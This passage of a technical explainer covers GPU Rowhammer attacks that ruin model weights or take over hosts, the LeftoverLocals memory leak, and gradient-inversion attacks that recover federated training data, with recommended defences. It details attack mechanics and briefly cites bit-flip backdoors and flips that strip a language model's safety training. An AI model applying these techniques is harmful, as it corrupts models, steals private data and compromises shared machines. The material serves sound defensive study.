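| Two | 0011 | Reports an error it can't repair, because 0000 and 1111 are equally near |
| Three | 0111 | "Repairs" it to 1111, which is wrong |

Real error-correcting codes need far fewer check bits. Nvidia doesn't publish its design, but in their GPUThor experiments, Lin and colleagues inferred from an A6000's behaviour that one byte of check bits protects each 16-byte block of data. When they flipped three bits in a block, the card recorded a single corrected error and flipped a fourth bit.

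### Why one flip can ruin a model

The damage depends on which bit flips and how the model stores its numbers. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For ordinary values, it represents

±2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1,024)

where *e* is the exponent and *f* the fraction. An 8-bit integer has no exponent.

| Format | Before | Bit that flips | After |
|---|---|---|---|
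| 16-bit floating point | 0.5 (0 01110 0000000000) | Top exponent bit | 32,768 (0 11110 0000000000) |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.5 (0 01110 0000000000) | Lowest fraction bit | About 0.5005 (0 01110 0000000001) |
| 8-bit integer | 3 (00000011) | Top bit | −125 (10000011) |

Nearly all weights in a neural network are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping it to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 65,536. Any neuron that uses the weight then produces an enormous total, and later layers pass the error on.

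In the GPUHammer experiments, Lin and colleagues tested five image classifiers with 16-bit weights on an A6000 with ECC switched off. A single flip in a top exponent bit cut the best classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among its 1,000 categories. Flips in the fraction bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The attacker didn't have to know the model or choose a weight. The team moved the model's memory by a random distance before each attempt, so the same weak cell held a different weight. The results are the worst of 50 attempts, which took about half an hour per model, though eight were usually enough. The attack was less effective on 32-bit weights because none of the flips the team had found fell on the top exponent bit.

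Storing a weight as an 8-bit integer limits how far a bit flip can move it. If each step is 0.004, the change from 3 to −125 takes the weight from 0.012 to −0.5, which may well be within the range of neighbouring weights. This limit is probably why integer weights held up better in the earlier experiment with electromagnetic pulses.

Quantised models are still vulnerable to bit flips chosen by an attacker. They usually store a scale factor for each group of weights, often as a floating-point number. One flip in the top exponent bit of a scale factor would multiply every weight in the group by 65,536. GPUHammer did not test quantised models, so it is unclear how often random flips would hit a scale factor.

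Lin and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 on attacks that are harder to notice than a model suddenly getting everything wrong. Li, Meng and colleagues used a single flip to plant a backdoor in an image classifier, which then gave the attacker's chosen answer when a particular pattern appeared. Coalson, Woo and colleagues used at most 25 flips to weaken a language model's safety training, so that it answered requests it would normally refuse. In both cases the attacker has to know the weights and flip particular bits. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so for such models the main difficulty is flipping the right bits. GPUHammer found only eight flips, which gave an attacker very little choice of which bits to change.

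### From a flipped bit to control of the host

Three attacks published in 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. A page table maps the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory, and GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as other data. A bit flip in the right place makes one of the program's addresses point to a page table. The program can then rewrite the table to give itself access to all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data.

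The next step is to reach the memory of the host, the computer that contains the GPU. Hu, Brown and colleagues did this in *GDDRHammer*, and a separate team did it with an attack called GeForge, both on machines with the IOMMU switched off. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in the computer's start-up settings. GPUBreach, published a day later, got past an active IOMMU by corrupting data that the GPU driver trusts.

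*GPUBreach* also describes attacks that stay within the GPU. The researchers read a language model's weights and stole secret keys from an Nvidia encryption library. They also changed one branch instruction in the library that multiplies matrices, which cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to 0%. This did not change the weights, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

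All of these attacks needed ECC to be off, which was realistic. GPUBreach found two cloud companies renting out these cards with ECC disabled by default. On an A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, so some owners had a reason to leave it off.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Main result | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined image classifiers | Off | Not relevant |
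| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of the host | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of the host | Off | On |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Control of the host | Off | Off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of the host | On | Off, or on with a rarer kind of error |

### How GPUThor defeated ECC

Earlier attacks on GPUs activated the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to their target. GPUThor uses a larger share of its activations on the rows next to the target, activating them up to 6.6 times as often. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia Ampere workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. Taking over a host with an A6000 required 1.1 minutes, including the search for usable flips, instead of nearly 22 hours.

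ECC would have repaired more than 99% of these flips because they were isolated. The team found roughly 190,000 flips in the 16 banks (sections of memory) that it tested, but only 387 cases of two flips in the same 16-byte block and two cases of three. However, an attacker can keep causing flips until two or three occur in the same block.

The researchers then switched ECC on and attacked four banks of the A6000, which took about a day per bank. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it silently miscorrected. The miscorrected error was enough to take control of the host, even with the IOMMU on, because the attacking program kept running.

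Some of the detected errors were also useful to the attacker. After such an error, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop its running programs, and during that time the attacker's program can still use the corrupted page table. Of the 94 errors, 26 fell in suitable places. This version of the attack reached the host only when the IOMMU was off. Finding suitable flips took about four days, but the final stage took less than two minutes.

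The researchers showed the takeover working with ECC on for only one card, the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says it worked on all four. They had rented the other three cards from a provider that did not let customers switch ECC on. The A5000 had far more double and triple flips than the A6000, so it would probably be easier to attack.

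An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier job, because every unrepairable error on these cards stops all programs and forces a reset. The team caused about one such error an hour. Each recovery takes around 20 minutes, so the team estimates that the attack could take a cloud machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The GPU also replaces the damaged row with a spare each time. After nine errors in one bank, which took 18 hours, the A6000 ran out of spares there and flagged itself as defective. A dishonest owner could presumably use this to claim a free replacement.

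### Memory without known flips

Consumer cards with GDDR6 can be vulnerable too. The GeForge attack caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, according to Schneier on Security. But some GDDR6 cards and several other types of memory have so far resisted these attacks.

| Memory | Where researchers found no flips | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, some cards | A10, L4, L40, newer workstation cards and laptop RTX 3080 | Other cards with GDDR6 are highly vulnerable |
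| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | Different access patterns might work |
| HBM2 | A30 | Laboratory equipment has flipped bits in HBM2 chips |
| HBM2e | A100 | Built-in ECC can hide single flips |

These failures to find flips don't prove that the memory is safe. In the GPUThor tests, Lin and colleagues tested only 1 GB of memory on each resistant card. They report no tests of HBM3, which Nvidia uses in the H100, or of GDDR7, although The Next Web says they found no flips on GDDR7.

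The Next Web also raises the possibility of a takeover on the A100, a data-centre GPU. The A100 has the same general kind of ECC, so three flips in one block could get past it, but the risk is hypothetical because nobody in these studies produced any flips on that GPU. The A100 also confines an unrepairable error to the program that triggered it, which makes disruption harder.

Phones and small AI computers normally use LPDDR memory. Researchers have flipped bits in several generations of it, and in one older attack they did so from a phone's built-in GPU. The GPUThor results don't carry over directly to these devices, but they may also be at risk, as large graphics cards are.

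### What Nvidia now recommends

In July 2025, Nvidia answered GPUHammer by recommending ECC, as The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) recounts. That was sound advice at the time, since ECC stopped every GPU attack then known. Nvidia issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, summarises it as follows:

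- Switch on ECC wherever the GPU supports it, but don't rely on it alone.
- Switch on the IOMMU and confirm that it is actually restricting the GPU's access to host memory.
- Use data-centre GPUs where security matters most.
- Watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and retired rows.
- Review who shares each GPU and how the system separates their work.

OSG adds that a driver update alone does not fix the problem. Tests so far support the advice to buy data-centre products, though the advice also suits Nvidia commercially. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the researchers also want stronger ECC and memory that counts how often each row is activated, but neither helps people who already own a vulnerable card. The researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026, which would make the attack easier for others to repeat.

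### LeftoverLocals and uncleared memory

A program can also read secrets from a GPU without flipping bits if the hardware doesn't clear its memory between users. Lin and colleagues cite 2014 work that recovered web pages from data left on GPUs. The best-known AI case is LeftoverLocals, which Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024.

GPU cores have a small, fast scratch area called local memory, separate from the DRAM. On some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, a new program could read data the previous program had left there. Google confirmed that some GPUs from Imagination, whose designs are used in phones, had the same flaw. Sorensen and Khlaaf found no such leak on the Nvidia, Intel and Arm GPUs they tested.

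On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 5.5 MB leaked each time a program ran on the GPU, which added up to about 181 MB per answer for a language model with seven billion weights. The attacker's program picked out the hidden state *h* for each token and multiplied it by the model's public weights, as in the radio attack on the Raspberry Pi. LeftoverLocals could reconstruct an answer with few mistakes because it read the actual values of *h*, which the radio attack has to estimate. The attacker needed to run a program on the same machine, such as an app on the user's phone.

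The fixes were uneven:

- Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips and patched some older devices, but an M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable in January 2024.
- Qualcomm released new firmware for some devices.
- Imagination fixed its driver software in December 2023, and phone makers then had to pass the fix on.
- AMD announced an optional mode that clears local memory between programs, which an administrator has to switch on.

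Any device that missed its update is presumably still vulnerable, so operators of fleets of older phones and tablets should check the GPU model and firmware version. Where no update exists, developers can make their programs overwrite local memory before finishing, though this makes the programs somewhat slower.

### What an operator can do, and how trouble shows

| Measure | What it helps prevent | Sign of trouble | What it can miss |
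|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Damage from single flips | More corrected errors, unrepairable errors, sudden resets, retired rows | Three or more flips in one block |
| IOMMU | Access from the GPU to host memory | Blocked accesses in the system log | Attacks through a flaw in the GPU driver |
| No sharing with untrusted code | Rowhammer and leftover-data attacks by other users | An unfamiliar program using the GPU | Malicious code in software the operator trusts |
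| Checking weights against a hash | Long-lasting changes to the model | A hash that no longer matches | Altered program code and changes between checks |

A few corrected errors are normal, because memory also fails through age and stray radiation. A sudden rise deserves attention, especially on a shared card. Alerts should trigger at a low count, because the GPUThor team found that the counter for corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stopped rising, so a low total doesn't prove that nothing happened. The record of retired rows is also incomplete, because the GPU doesn't retire a row after a miscorrected error.

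Keeping untrusted code off the GPU is the most effective measure, since every attack in this section starts with a program that the attacker runs there. Untrusted code includes other customers' jobs, packages that a training script downloads, and code that an AI agent writes. Where customers have to share a large server GPU, the operator can use Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature to give each of them separate memory channels, which keeps an attacker's data out of the banks that hold another customer's weights. GPUBreach does not cover GPUs divided in this way, so it is still unknown how well the feature protects against page-table attacks.

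To check the weights, the operator first verifies the signature on the model file and loads it. Loading software often rearranges or converts the weights, so the operator must compute the reference hash from the accelerator's memory straight after loading. The hash should cover the scale factors as well as the weights. The checking program later reads the same data back from the accelerator's memory, since rereading the file on disk would not reveal changes to the copy in use. It then computes the hash again and compares it with the reference.

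Hashing a small model takes little time. A processor that can hash 1 GB per second would need about four seconds for a 4 GB model, and it can spread out the work by checking one layer at a time. If the hashes differ, reloading the model removes the damage, but the operator should also save the error logs and look for the cause.

The reference hash and the checking program should be stored where code on the GPU can't change them. The check could then also catch changes to the weights like those in the Eclypsium demonstration, although an attacker who controls the host can still fake the result. The check also misses attacks like the one on the matrix library, so it works best alongside the stored test inputs described earlier, which exercise the program code as well as the weights.

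How much of this protection a small device needs depends on what else runs on it. A phone that runs third-party apps is more exposed than a camera that runs only its maker's software. Many embedded controllers have no DRAM and keep their weights in flash and a different type of working memory, where Rowhammer doesn't apply. Hash checks are still useful on these devices because voltage glitching and worn-out flash can also corrupt weights.

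## How gradients reveal training data

In federated training, whoever receives a device's gradient can sometimes recover a training sample exactly by division. More often, they have to search for data that would have produced the same gradient.

### Recovering one sample by division

For an input *x*, a neuron in the first layer with weights *w* and bias *b* computes the total

*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*

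Let *c* be the rate at which the model's error changes as *z* rises. Raising the bias by a small amount raises *z* by the same amount. Raising a weight by a small amount raises *z* by that amount times the matching input. The gradients are therefore

gradient for the weights = *c* × *x*

gradient for the bias = *c*

The server can recover *x* by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, which cancels *c*. For example, if a sample has two pixels, *x* = (0.2, 0.7), and *c* is −0.5, the device sends (−0.1, −0.35) for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. Dividing the first by the second gives (0.2, 0.7), the original sample.

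Devices normally train on a batch of samples, so the samples' gradients get mixed. The table adds a second sample, (0.6, 0.1), with a *c* of 0.3.

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | (−0.1, −0.35) | −0.5 | (0.2, 0.7) |
| Second sample | (0.18, 0.03) | 0.3 | (0.6, 0.1) |
| Both together | (0.08, −0.32) | −0.2 | (−0.4, 1.6) |

The server sees only the last row, and its ratio matches neither sample. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the ratio isn't a possible image. Devices usually send the average instead of the sum, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio still contains information, because it equals 2.5 times the first sample minus 1.5 times the second. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, point out that these multipliers always add to 1, which narrows down where the original samples can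 be.

The server can separate the two samples if another neuron responds to only one of them. Many networks use ReLU, which turns any negative total into zero. A sample that gives a neuron a negative total has no effect on the error through that neuron, so it adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. If a second neuron responds only to (0.6, 0.1), its ratio reveals that sample exactly. The server can then run the sample through its own copy of the model to find that *c* was 0.3 at the first neuron. Subtracting the sample's share leaves

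(0.08, −0.32) − (0.18, 0.03) = (−0.1, −0.35) for the weights

−0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5 for the bias

and the ratio is once again (0.2, 0.7).

### The cascading attack

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, published in September 2026, describes a method that repeats this subtraction. The server computes the ratio for every neuron and picks out the real samples. It subtracts their share from the whole gradient, which leaves some of the remaining neurons with only one unknown sample, and then starts again. The method borrows from a type of error-correcting code in which each recovered piece of a message helps decode the next.

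The server tests each candidate before subtracting it, because subtracting a mixture by mistake would spoil every later step. The test tries every possible label. In a classifier, the error signal for each class is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the signals are (0.2, 0.5, −0.7) when the third class is correct and (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3) when the first is. Each label therefore gives a different *c*, which the server compares with the bias gradient it received. Only a real sample with its true label matches, so a match confirms the image and identifies its label without access to the original data.

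The passive attack recovered 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The result depends heavily on the data and the batch size.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
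| HARUS, phone motion data | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The loop can start only if some neurons respond to just one sample. Some neurons respond only to unusual images, and the attack recovers those images first. If every neuron instead responded to each image with a probability of one half, independently of the others, the chance that a given neuron would respond to exactly one of 100 images would be about 1 in 10²⁸. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive rounds, 61 in total, and then could recover no more. The images recovered early tended to be darker than the rest. In medical data, the patients with the most unusual records may therefore be the most exposed, though the researchers didn't test this.

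The attack needs a first layer in which every neuron receives the whole input and uses ReLU. Most image models start with convolutional layers, where each neuron receives only a small patch, and the researchers leave those to future work. The attack also needs the gradient of a single training step. When a device takes several steps before replying, the server has only the model's weights from before the first step and after the last (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026, *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*).

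The test network was also simple, with two layers and 1,000 neurons in the first. The paper's abstract calls the network honestly trained, but the passive tests used freshly initialised weights, so they represent the first round of training. The experiments used 64-bit arithmetic, whereas training normally uses 32 or 16 bits, where larger rounding errors could make repeated subtraction less reliable.

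### Searching for data that gives the same gradient

When division doesn't work, the server can use gradient matching, which Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced. It works like ordinary training in reverse, keeping the weights fixed and changing the data:

1. Fill a dummy image and a dummy label with random numbers.
2. Run them through the shared model and compute their gradient, *g′*.
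3. Measure its squared distance from the device's gradient, *D* = ‖*g′* − *g*‖².
4. Change the dummy image and label slightly to make *D* smaller, and repeat from the second step.

In the two-pixel example, the device's gradient, with the bias last, was (−0.1, −0.35, −0.5). If a dummy image of (0.5, 0.5) gives a gradient of (−0.2, −0.2, −0.4), *D* is 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.0425. If changing the image to (0.3, 0.6) gives (−0.15, −0.3, −0.5), *D* falls to 0.005, so the search is moving in the right direction.

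Zhu and colleagues recovered almost exact copies of small photographs and faces from the gradients of a deep image classifier, though they made the task easier by using random weights and replacing ReLU with a smoother function. In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) found that the search often failed to converge on the right answer, and that guessing the label was unnecessary. For a single sample, only the correct class has a negative error signal, so the signs in the last layer's gradient reveal the label.

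A batch's gradient is harder to match than a single image's. The gradient doesn't depend on the order of the samples, so a batch of eight images has 40,320 equally good arrangements. Zhu and colleagues suspected that this made it hard to choose a search direction. They got better results by updating one dummy image at a time, but larger batches still took longer.

Very different images can also have similar gradients, and many of these images look like noise. Attackers therefore add a prior, an assumption about what real images look like. Bouros and Liavas describe an early version by Geiping and colleagues, which penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels. Other attacks use the averages that some models store about their training data, but many federated models do not store them.

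Newer attacks often use what an image generator has learned from other images. The generator turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and the attacker searches for the right list instead of adjusting each pixel. This greatly reduces the number of possible solutions, according to *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which covers attacks on vision models fine-tuned with LoRA. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values, while a generator might need only a few hundred. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) says that generators have improved both the quality and the scale of reconstructions.

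The generator usually must be trained on images similar to the victim's, which an attacker may not have. It can also add convincing details that were not in the original. A sharp reconstruction of a face is therefore weaker evidence of a leak than an exact match found by division.

Bouros and Liavas combine the two approaches. They search for images with the right gradient, but steer the search towards the combinations that the ratios allow. They tested the method on batches of 128 small photographs, using a trained network with three fully connected layers, and scored how visibly the reconstructions differed from the originals, where 0 means identical. Their best version scored 0.092, compared with 0.406 for ordinary gradient matching. Those tests used a variant of ReLU that lets a small signal through when the total is negative. With ordinary ReLU, the same version scored 0.664, because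 at most ten neurons in the second layer were active and there were too few ratios to guide the search. Each result is an average over only five batches.

The server doesn't need to know the exact batch size for this attack. The search sometimes returns the same image twice and misses another, so looking for more images than the batch contains helps. For 16 photographs, one version's score improved from 0.161 to 0.034 when the researchers searched for 32 images and kept the best 16.

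### Why text can be tested word by word

Gradient matching is poorly suited to text because tokens are discrete. A slightly wrong pixel hardly matters in an image, but there is no token halfway between "benign" and "malignant", and choosing the wrong one changes the meaning. However, tokens come from a finite list, so an attacker can test every entry.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The first attention layer, which relates tokens to each other, multiplies these embeddings by weights. Let each row of *Z* be the embedding of one token in the batch, and let *E* describe how the error depends on the results of the multiplication. The gradient for these weights is

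*G* = *Z*ᵀ*E*

Each column of the gradient matrix *G* is a mixture of the embeddings in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers, these mixtures fill only part of the embedding space, and *G* is called low-rank. The embedding of a token from the batch always lies in that part, while the embedding of any other token almost never does.

Suppose embeddings have three numbers and the batch contains "fever" (1, 0, 1) and "cough" (0, 1, 1). Without receiving the words, the server gets a gradient with columns such as (2, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 0). These columns are mixtures of the two embeddings, and in every such mixture the third number is the sum of the first two. The server can therefore check which words in its vocabulary have embeddings that fit this pattern.

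| Candidate | Embedding | Sum of the first two numbers | Third number | In the batch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fever | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| cough | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| banana | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | No |

A third word could break the pattern. The mixtures would then fill the whole space, and every candidate would pass.

*DAGER* (2024) introduced an attack that uses this test to let a server that only observes gradients recover whole batches of text. The test shows which tokens are present when applied to the first attention layer, and helps put them in order when applied to the second. In models that write text from left to right, the second layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the server can start with a likely first token, try each possible next token and keep the sequences that pass the test.

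The researchers measured success with ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in individual tokens out of 100. The table gives their results for sentences from film reviews.

| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 (768 numbers per embedding) | Llama 2 7B (4,096 numbers per embedding) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0 | 99.7 |

The sharp fall for GPT-2 fits the theory, because a batch of 64 such sentences can easily contain more than 768 tokens. The larger model leaked more text because its embeddings are longer. On BERT, the score was 100 for one sentence but 37.1 for eight. BERT processes text in both directions, so every token affects every other, and the server has to test whole sentences instead of building them up one token at a time.

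The test is also sensitive to small errors, because rounding or added noise, such as that used for differential privacy, can push a correct token just outside the allowed space. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, avoid the yes-or-no decision by starting with random embeddings, moving them gradually closer to the allowed space and only then choosing the nearest tokens. This also helps with models that read in both directions. On EmbeddingGemma, which has 300 million weights, they reached a ROUGE-1 score of about 60 for batches of 16 passages. But they assumed that the server knew the number of texts and their lengths, and they chose the starting points using statistics from WikiText, which also supplied the test passages. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of text to expect might do worse.

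### When the attacker is another participant

Participating devices can read updates, as the server can. Each device receives the shared model before and after each round, and the difference between the two reveals the average gradient of all the devices. A device can subtract its own contribution and try to recover the others' training data from the rest. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates but not this average.

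The average contains text from many devices, so it often has too many tokens for the DAGER test. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) get around this limit in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, using the same kind of loop as the cascading attack. In many models, the gradient for the embedding table has one row per token, and rows for unused tokens are zero, so the attacker can easily list most of the words in the text. A language model then helps arrange them into candidate sentences. If a candidate's gradient appears consistently in the average, the attacker accepts the sentence, subtracts its gradient and looks for more.

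The researchers tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 128 review sentences from four devices. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly, and subtracting them exposed another 49. On batches with more tokens than the usual limit, they recovered at most 80.2% of sentences. They report that every accepted sentence was real for shorter texts, but only two-thirds were correct for emails of up to 96 tokens. The full attack works only on models with a particular internal layout, such as Pythia and GPT-J.

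In the same tests, DAGER recovered no sentences exactly, even in batches below its limit. Scoring may explain part of the difference between this result and its near-perfect scores in the table. When a model learns to predict the next token, the last token of each sentence is a target but never an input. An attack that tests inputs can therefore miss it, which barely affects ROUGE-1 but means the sentence isn't recovered exactly.

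### What a server gains by altering the model

An active server can choose weights and biases that keep samples apart in the gradient. In the cascading attack, for example, the server adjusts the first layer's biases so that the right number of neurons respond to only one or a few samples. Without any example data, this raised the share of images recovered from batches of 300 ImageNet photographs from 11.9% to 98.0%. A server that has a batch of similar data can set the biases more precisely, which raised recovery for 256 images of handwritten letters and digits from 0.5% to 100%.

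An active server can also confirm that it has isolated one record. This matters for tabular data, where a wrong reconstruction can look as plausible as a right one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the server gives several neurons the same weights but different biases, so that each responds above a different threshold. Suppose one neuron responds to patients over 40 and another to patients over 50. The difference between their gradients comes only from patients aged 41 to 50, provided that each patient's record is multiplied by the same factor *c* in both gradients. A server that controls the later layers can roughly arrange this. A mathematical test then shows whether there is exactly one patient in that age range. If there are more, the server moves the thresholds closer together in the next round.

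This attack takes several rounds with the same data, and it works only if the devices accept each altered model without checking it. The server then gets exact records, including the value the model was supposed to predict, such as a person's income.

Tampering also helps an attacker when devices fine-tune with LoRA and send gradients only for the small matrices *A* and *B*. DAGER can attack these gradients passively, and scored about 94 to 95 on Llama 2 with a rank of 256. But *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) points out that DAGER needs the batch to contain no more tokens than the rank, which is usually between 1 and 64. A single long sentence can exceed 64 tokens.

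MineGrad uses a sabotaged pretrained model to get around this limit. Language models add a position code to each embedding to record the token's place in the sentence. The server gives each position its own pair of very large values, about 100 in size, while ordinary embedding values are between −1 and 1. The server sets up *A* so that each column of *B* picks out one position. That column's gradient contains every token in the sentence, each multiplied by the product of two of its values. This product is about 100 × 100 = 10,000 in size for the chosen token and at most about 1 for the others, so the chosen token dominates the gradient. The server then subtracts the position code and identifies the word.

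Each layer reveals only as many tokens as the rank, but the server can target different positions in different layers, so a low rank is not a reliable defence. With a rank of 4, the researchers recovered a 16-token sentence using four layers. In tests on RoBERTa and the smaller version of BERT, they recovered single sentences almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98 out of 1 for both wording and order. BERT-large was somewhat harder, with wording scores between 0.73 and 0.82.

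| Sentences in the batch | Tokens recovered across five datasets |
|---|---|
| 8 | 97.8% to 99.8% |
| 16 | 85.8% to 91.1% |
| 32 | 60.2% to 66.3% |
| 64 | 41.6% to 52.2% |

Recovery falls because the server gets an average of the words in the same position in different sentences, and has to work out which words would give that average. The same approach recovered recognisable small photographs from a vision model, which DAGER can't do because images have no vocabulary to test.

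The sabotaged model is useless for its official task, so a participant who measured its accuracy before training would probably notice. Sami and colleagues argue that federated training often runs unattended, such as while a phone charges overnight, and that the server needs only one round. That is plausible for phones, but less so for hospitals whose staff evaluate each model. Inspecting the model would not reveal a passive attack.

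Fine-tuning can also leak a lot of training data to a passive server if the added modules are in the wrong place. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attacked models with an adapter, a small trainable module, directly after the embedding table. The adapter receives the token embeddings before any other layer has mixed them, so the server can test every token in the vocabulary against the adapter's gradient. They report ROUGE scores above 99 for batches of up to 128 on models including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. The attack doesn't carry over directly to LoRA, which developers usually apply inside the attention layers. Developers can avoid this leak by not training an adapter directly after the embedding table.

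## Gradient leakage in real federated training, and the defences

Most attacks in the previous section start from the gradient of a single training step. In a real federated job, a device often takes many steps before it sends an update, and it may compress the update or add noise. At the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, two teams that studied a passive server drew nearly opposite conclusions about how much private data still leaks. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, found the threat to practical systems limited and easy to defend against. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, reconstructed medical images in settings they call realistic.

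### Where the two studies differ

Du and colleagues had a device train on four small photographs several times before sending its update to the server. They scored the reconstructions with LPIPS, which compares images using features from a neural network. A score of 0 means identical, and they treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. One attack's reconstructions scored 0.019 after one training step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. Extra steps make the images harder to reconstruct because the device computes each later gradient on weights that have already changed, and the server doesn't have those weights.

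When the device split its data into small batches, the attacks failed after three to six batches, even if the server knew the training settings. They also worked poorly on batches of more than about 30 images or on images larger than 64 by 64 pixels. The reconstructed images often lost fine details. One showed the outline of a clock but not the time.

Fan and colleagues tested the FedLeak attack on 100 simulated devices, each holding 200 images of lung and colon tissue. They measured the quality of the reconstructed images with PSNR, a logarithmic score for pixel error. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, a PSNR of 20 means a typical error of 0.1, and a PSNR of 10 means about 0.32. Both teams regard a score below 10 as revealing nothing private. FedLeak scored 18.4 when devices took one training step and 13.55 when they took 12, about one pass through their data. Three volunteers judged that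 20.4% of the reconstructions in the 12-step setting clearly showed the same thing as the originals, compared with 0.35% for an older attack that used an image generator.

FedLeak outperforms earlier attacks because it searches more effectively for an image that matches the gradient. Fan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks produced noisy images because the search never reached a good match, not because many images fit the gradient equally well. FedLeak matches only the largest half of the gradient's entries and looks slightly ahead before each step, which prevents overshooting. A full attack takes about 20 minutes on one consumer GPU.

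| | The sceptics' tests | FedLeak's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Local steps | 1 to 10 | 1 to 12 |
| Batch size | 4 or 8 with several steps, up to 100 with one | 16 with several steps, up to 64 with one |
| Model | Several image classifiers, attacked during 100 rounds of training | Mainly a small pretrained classifier, attacked at intervals over 10,000 rounds |
| Attacker's knowledge of the data | In some tests, a generator trained on other images or averages stored in the model | Only general assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels are similar |
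| Data on a typical device | Thousands to tens of thousands of samples | 200 images |

The quality of the attack explains much of the disagreement. In Fan and colleagues' tests, three older attacks scored between 8.6 and 10.4 after 12 steps, which fits the sceptics' results. Assumptions about the number of steps and the attacker's knowledge don't explain the disagreement, because the numbers of steps are similar and the sceptics sometimes gave the attacker more knowledge.

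The teams also disagree about what counts as a leak. After 12 steps, FedLeak's LPIPS score was 0.345, which is clearly a failed reconstruction by the sceptics' standard, although scores for different kinds of image are only roughly comparable. But a hospital would suffer a serious breach if an attacker recovered recognisable versions of a fifth of its images.

The amount of data on each device also matters. A device with 10,000 images and batches of 16 would take 625 steps per pass, far more than either team tested. FedLeak's score was still falling at 12 steps, so the sceptics may well be right about large image collections but wrong about small ones.

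They also prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the gradient, at least one other batch gives the same gradient. This rules out only guaranteed exact recovery. The gradient of Fan and colleagues' small classifier has about 4.9 million numbers, while a batch of 64 of their colour images has about 9.6 million. FedLeak still scored 16.1 on such a batch, probably because most of the other batches that give the same gradient don't look like real images.

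The other dispute is about when leakage stops. In the sceptics' tests, reconstructions from one classifier became useless after about 15 rounds. Fan and colleagues found that randomly initialised weights leaked more than pretrained ones, but the attack barely weakened further after the first several rounds. It would therefore be unwise to assume that late rounds are safe.

### What the attacks of 2026 add

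Both teams worked on images, and Du and colleagues called the risk to language models underexplored. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, studied attacks on text by a passive server. Their attack shortlists likely tokens and joins them into candidate sentences with the language model's help. It then picks the few sentences whose gradients add up to the gradient the server received. On batches of 16 long film reviews and a model with six billion weights, it scored 76.4 out of 100 for matching words in the right order, compared with 31.6 for DAGER, the earlier text attack. SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

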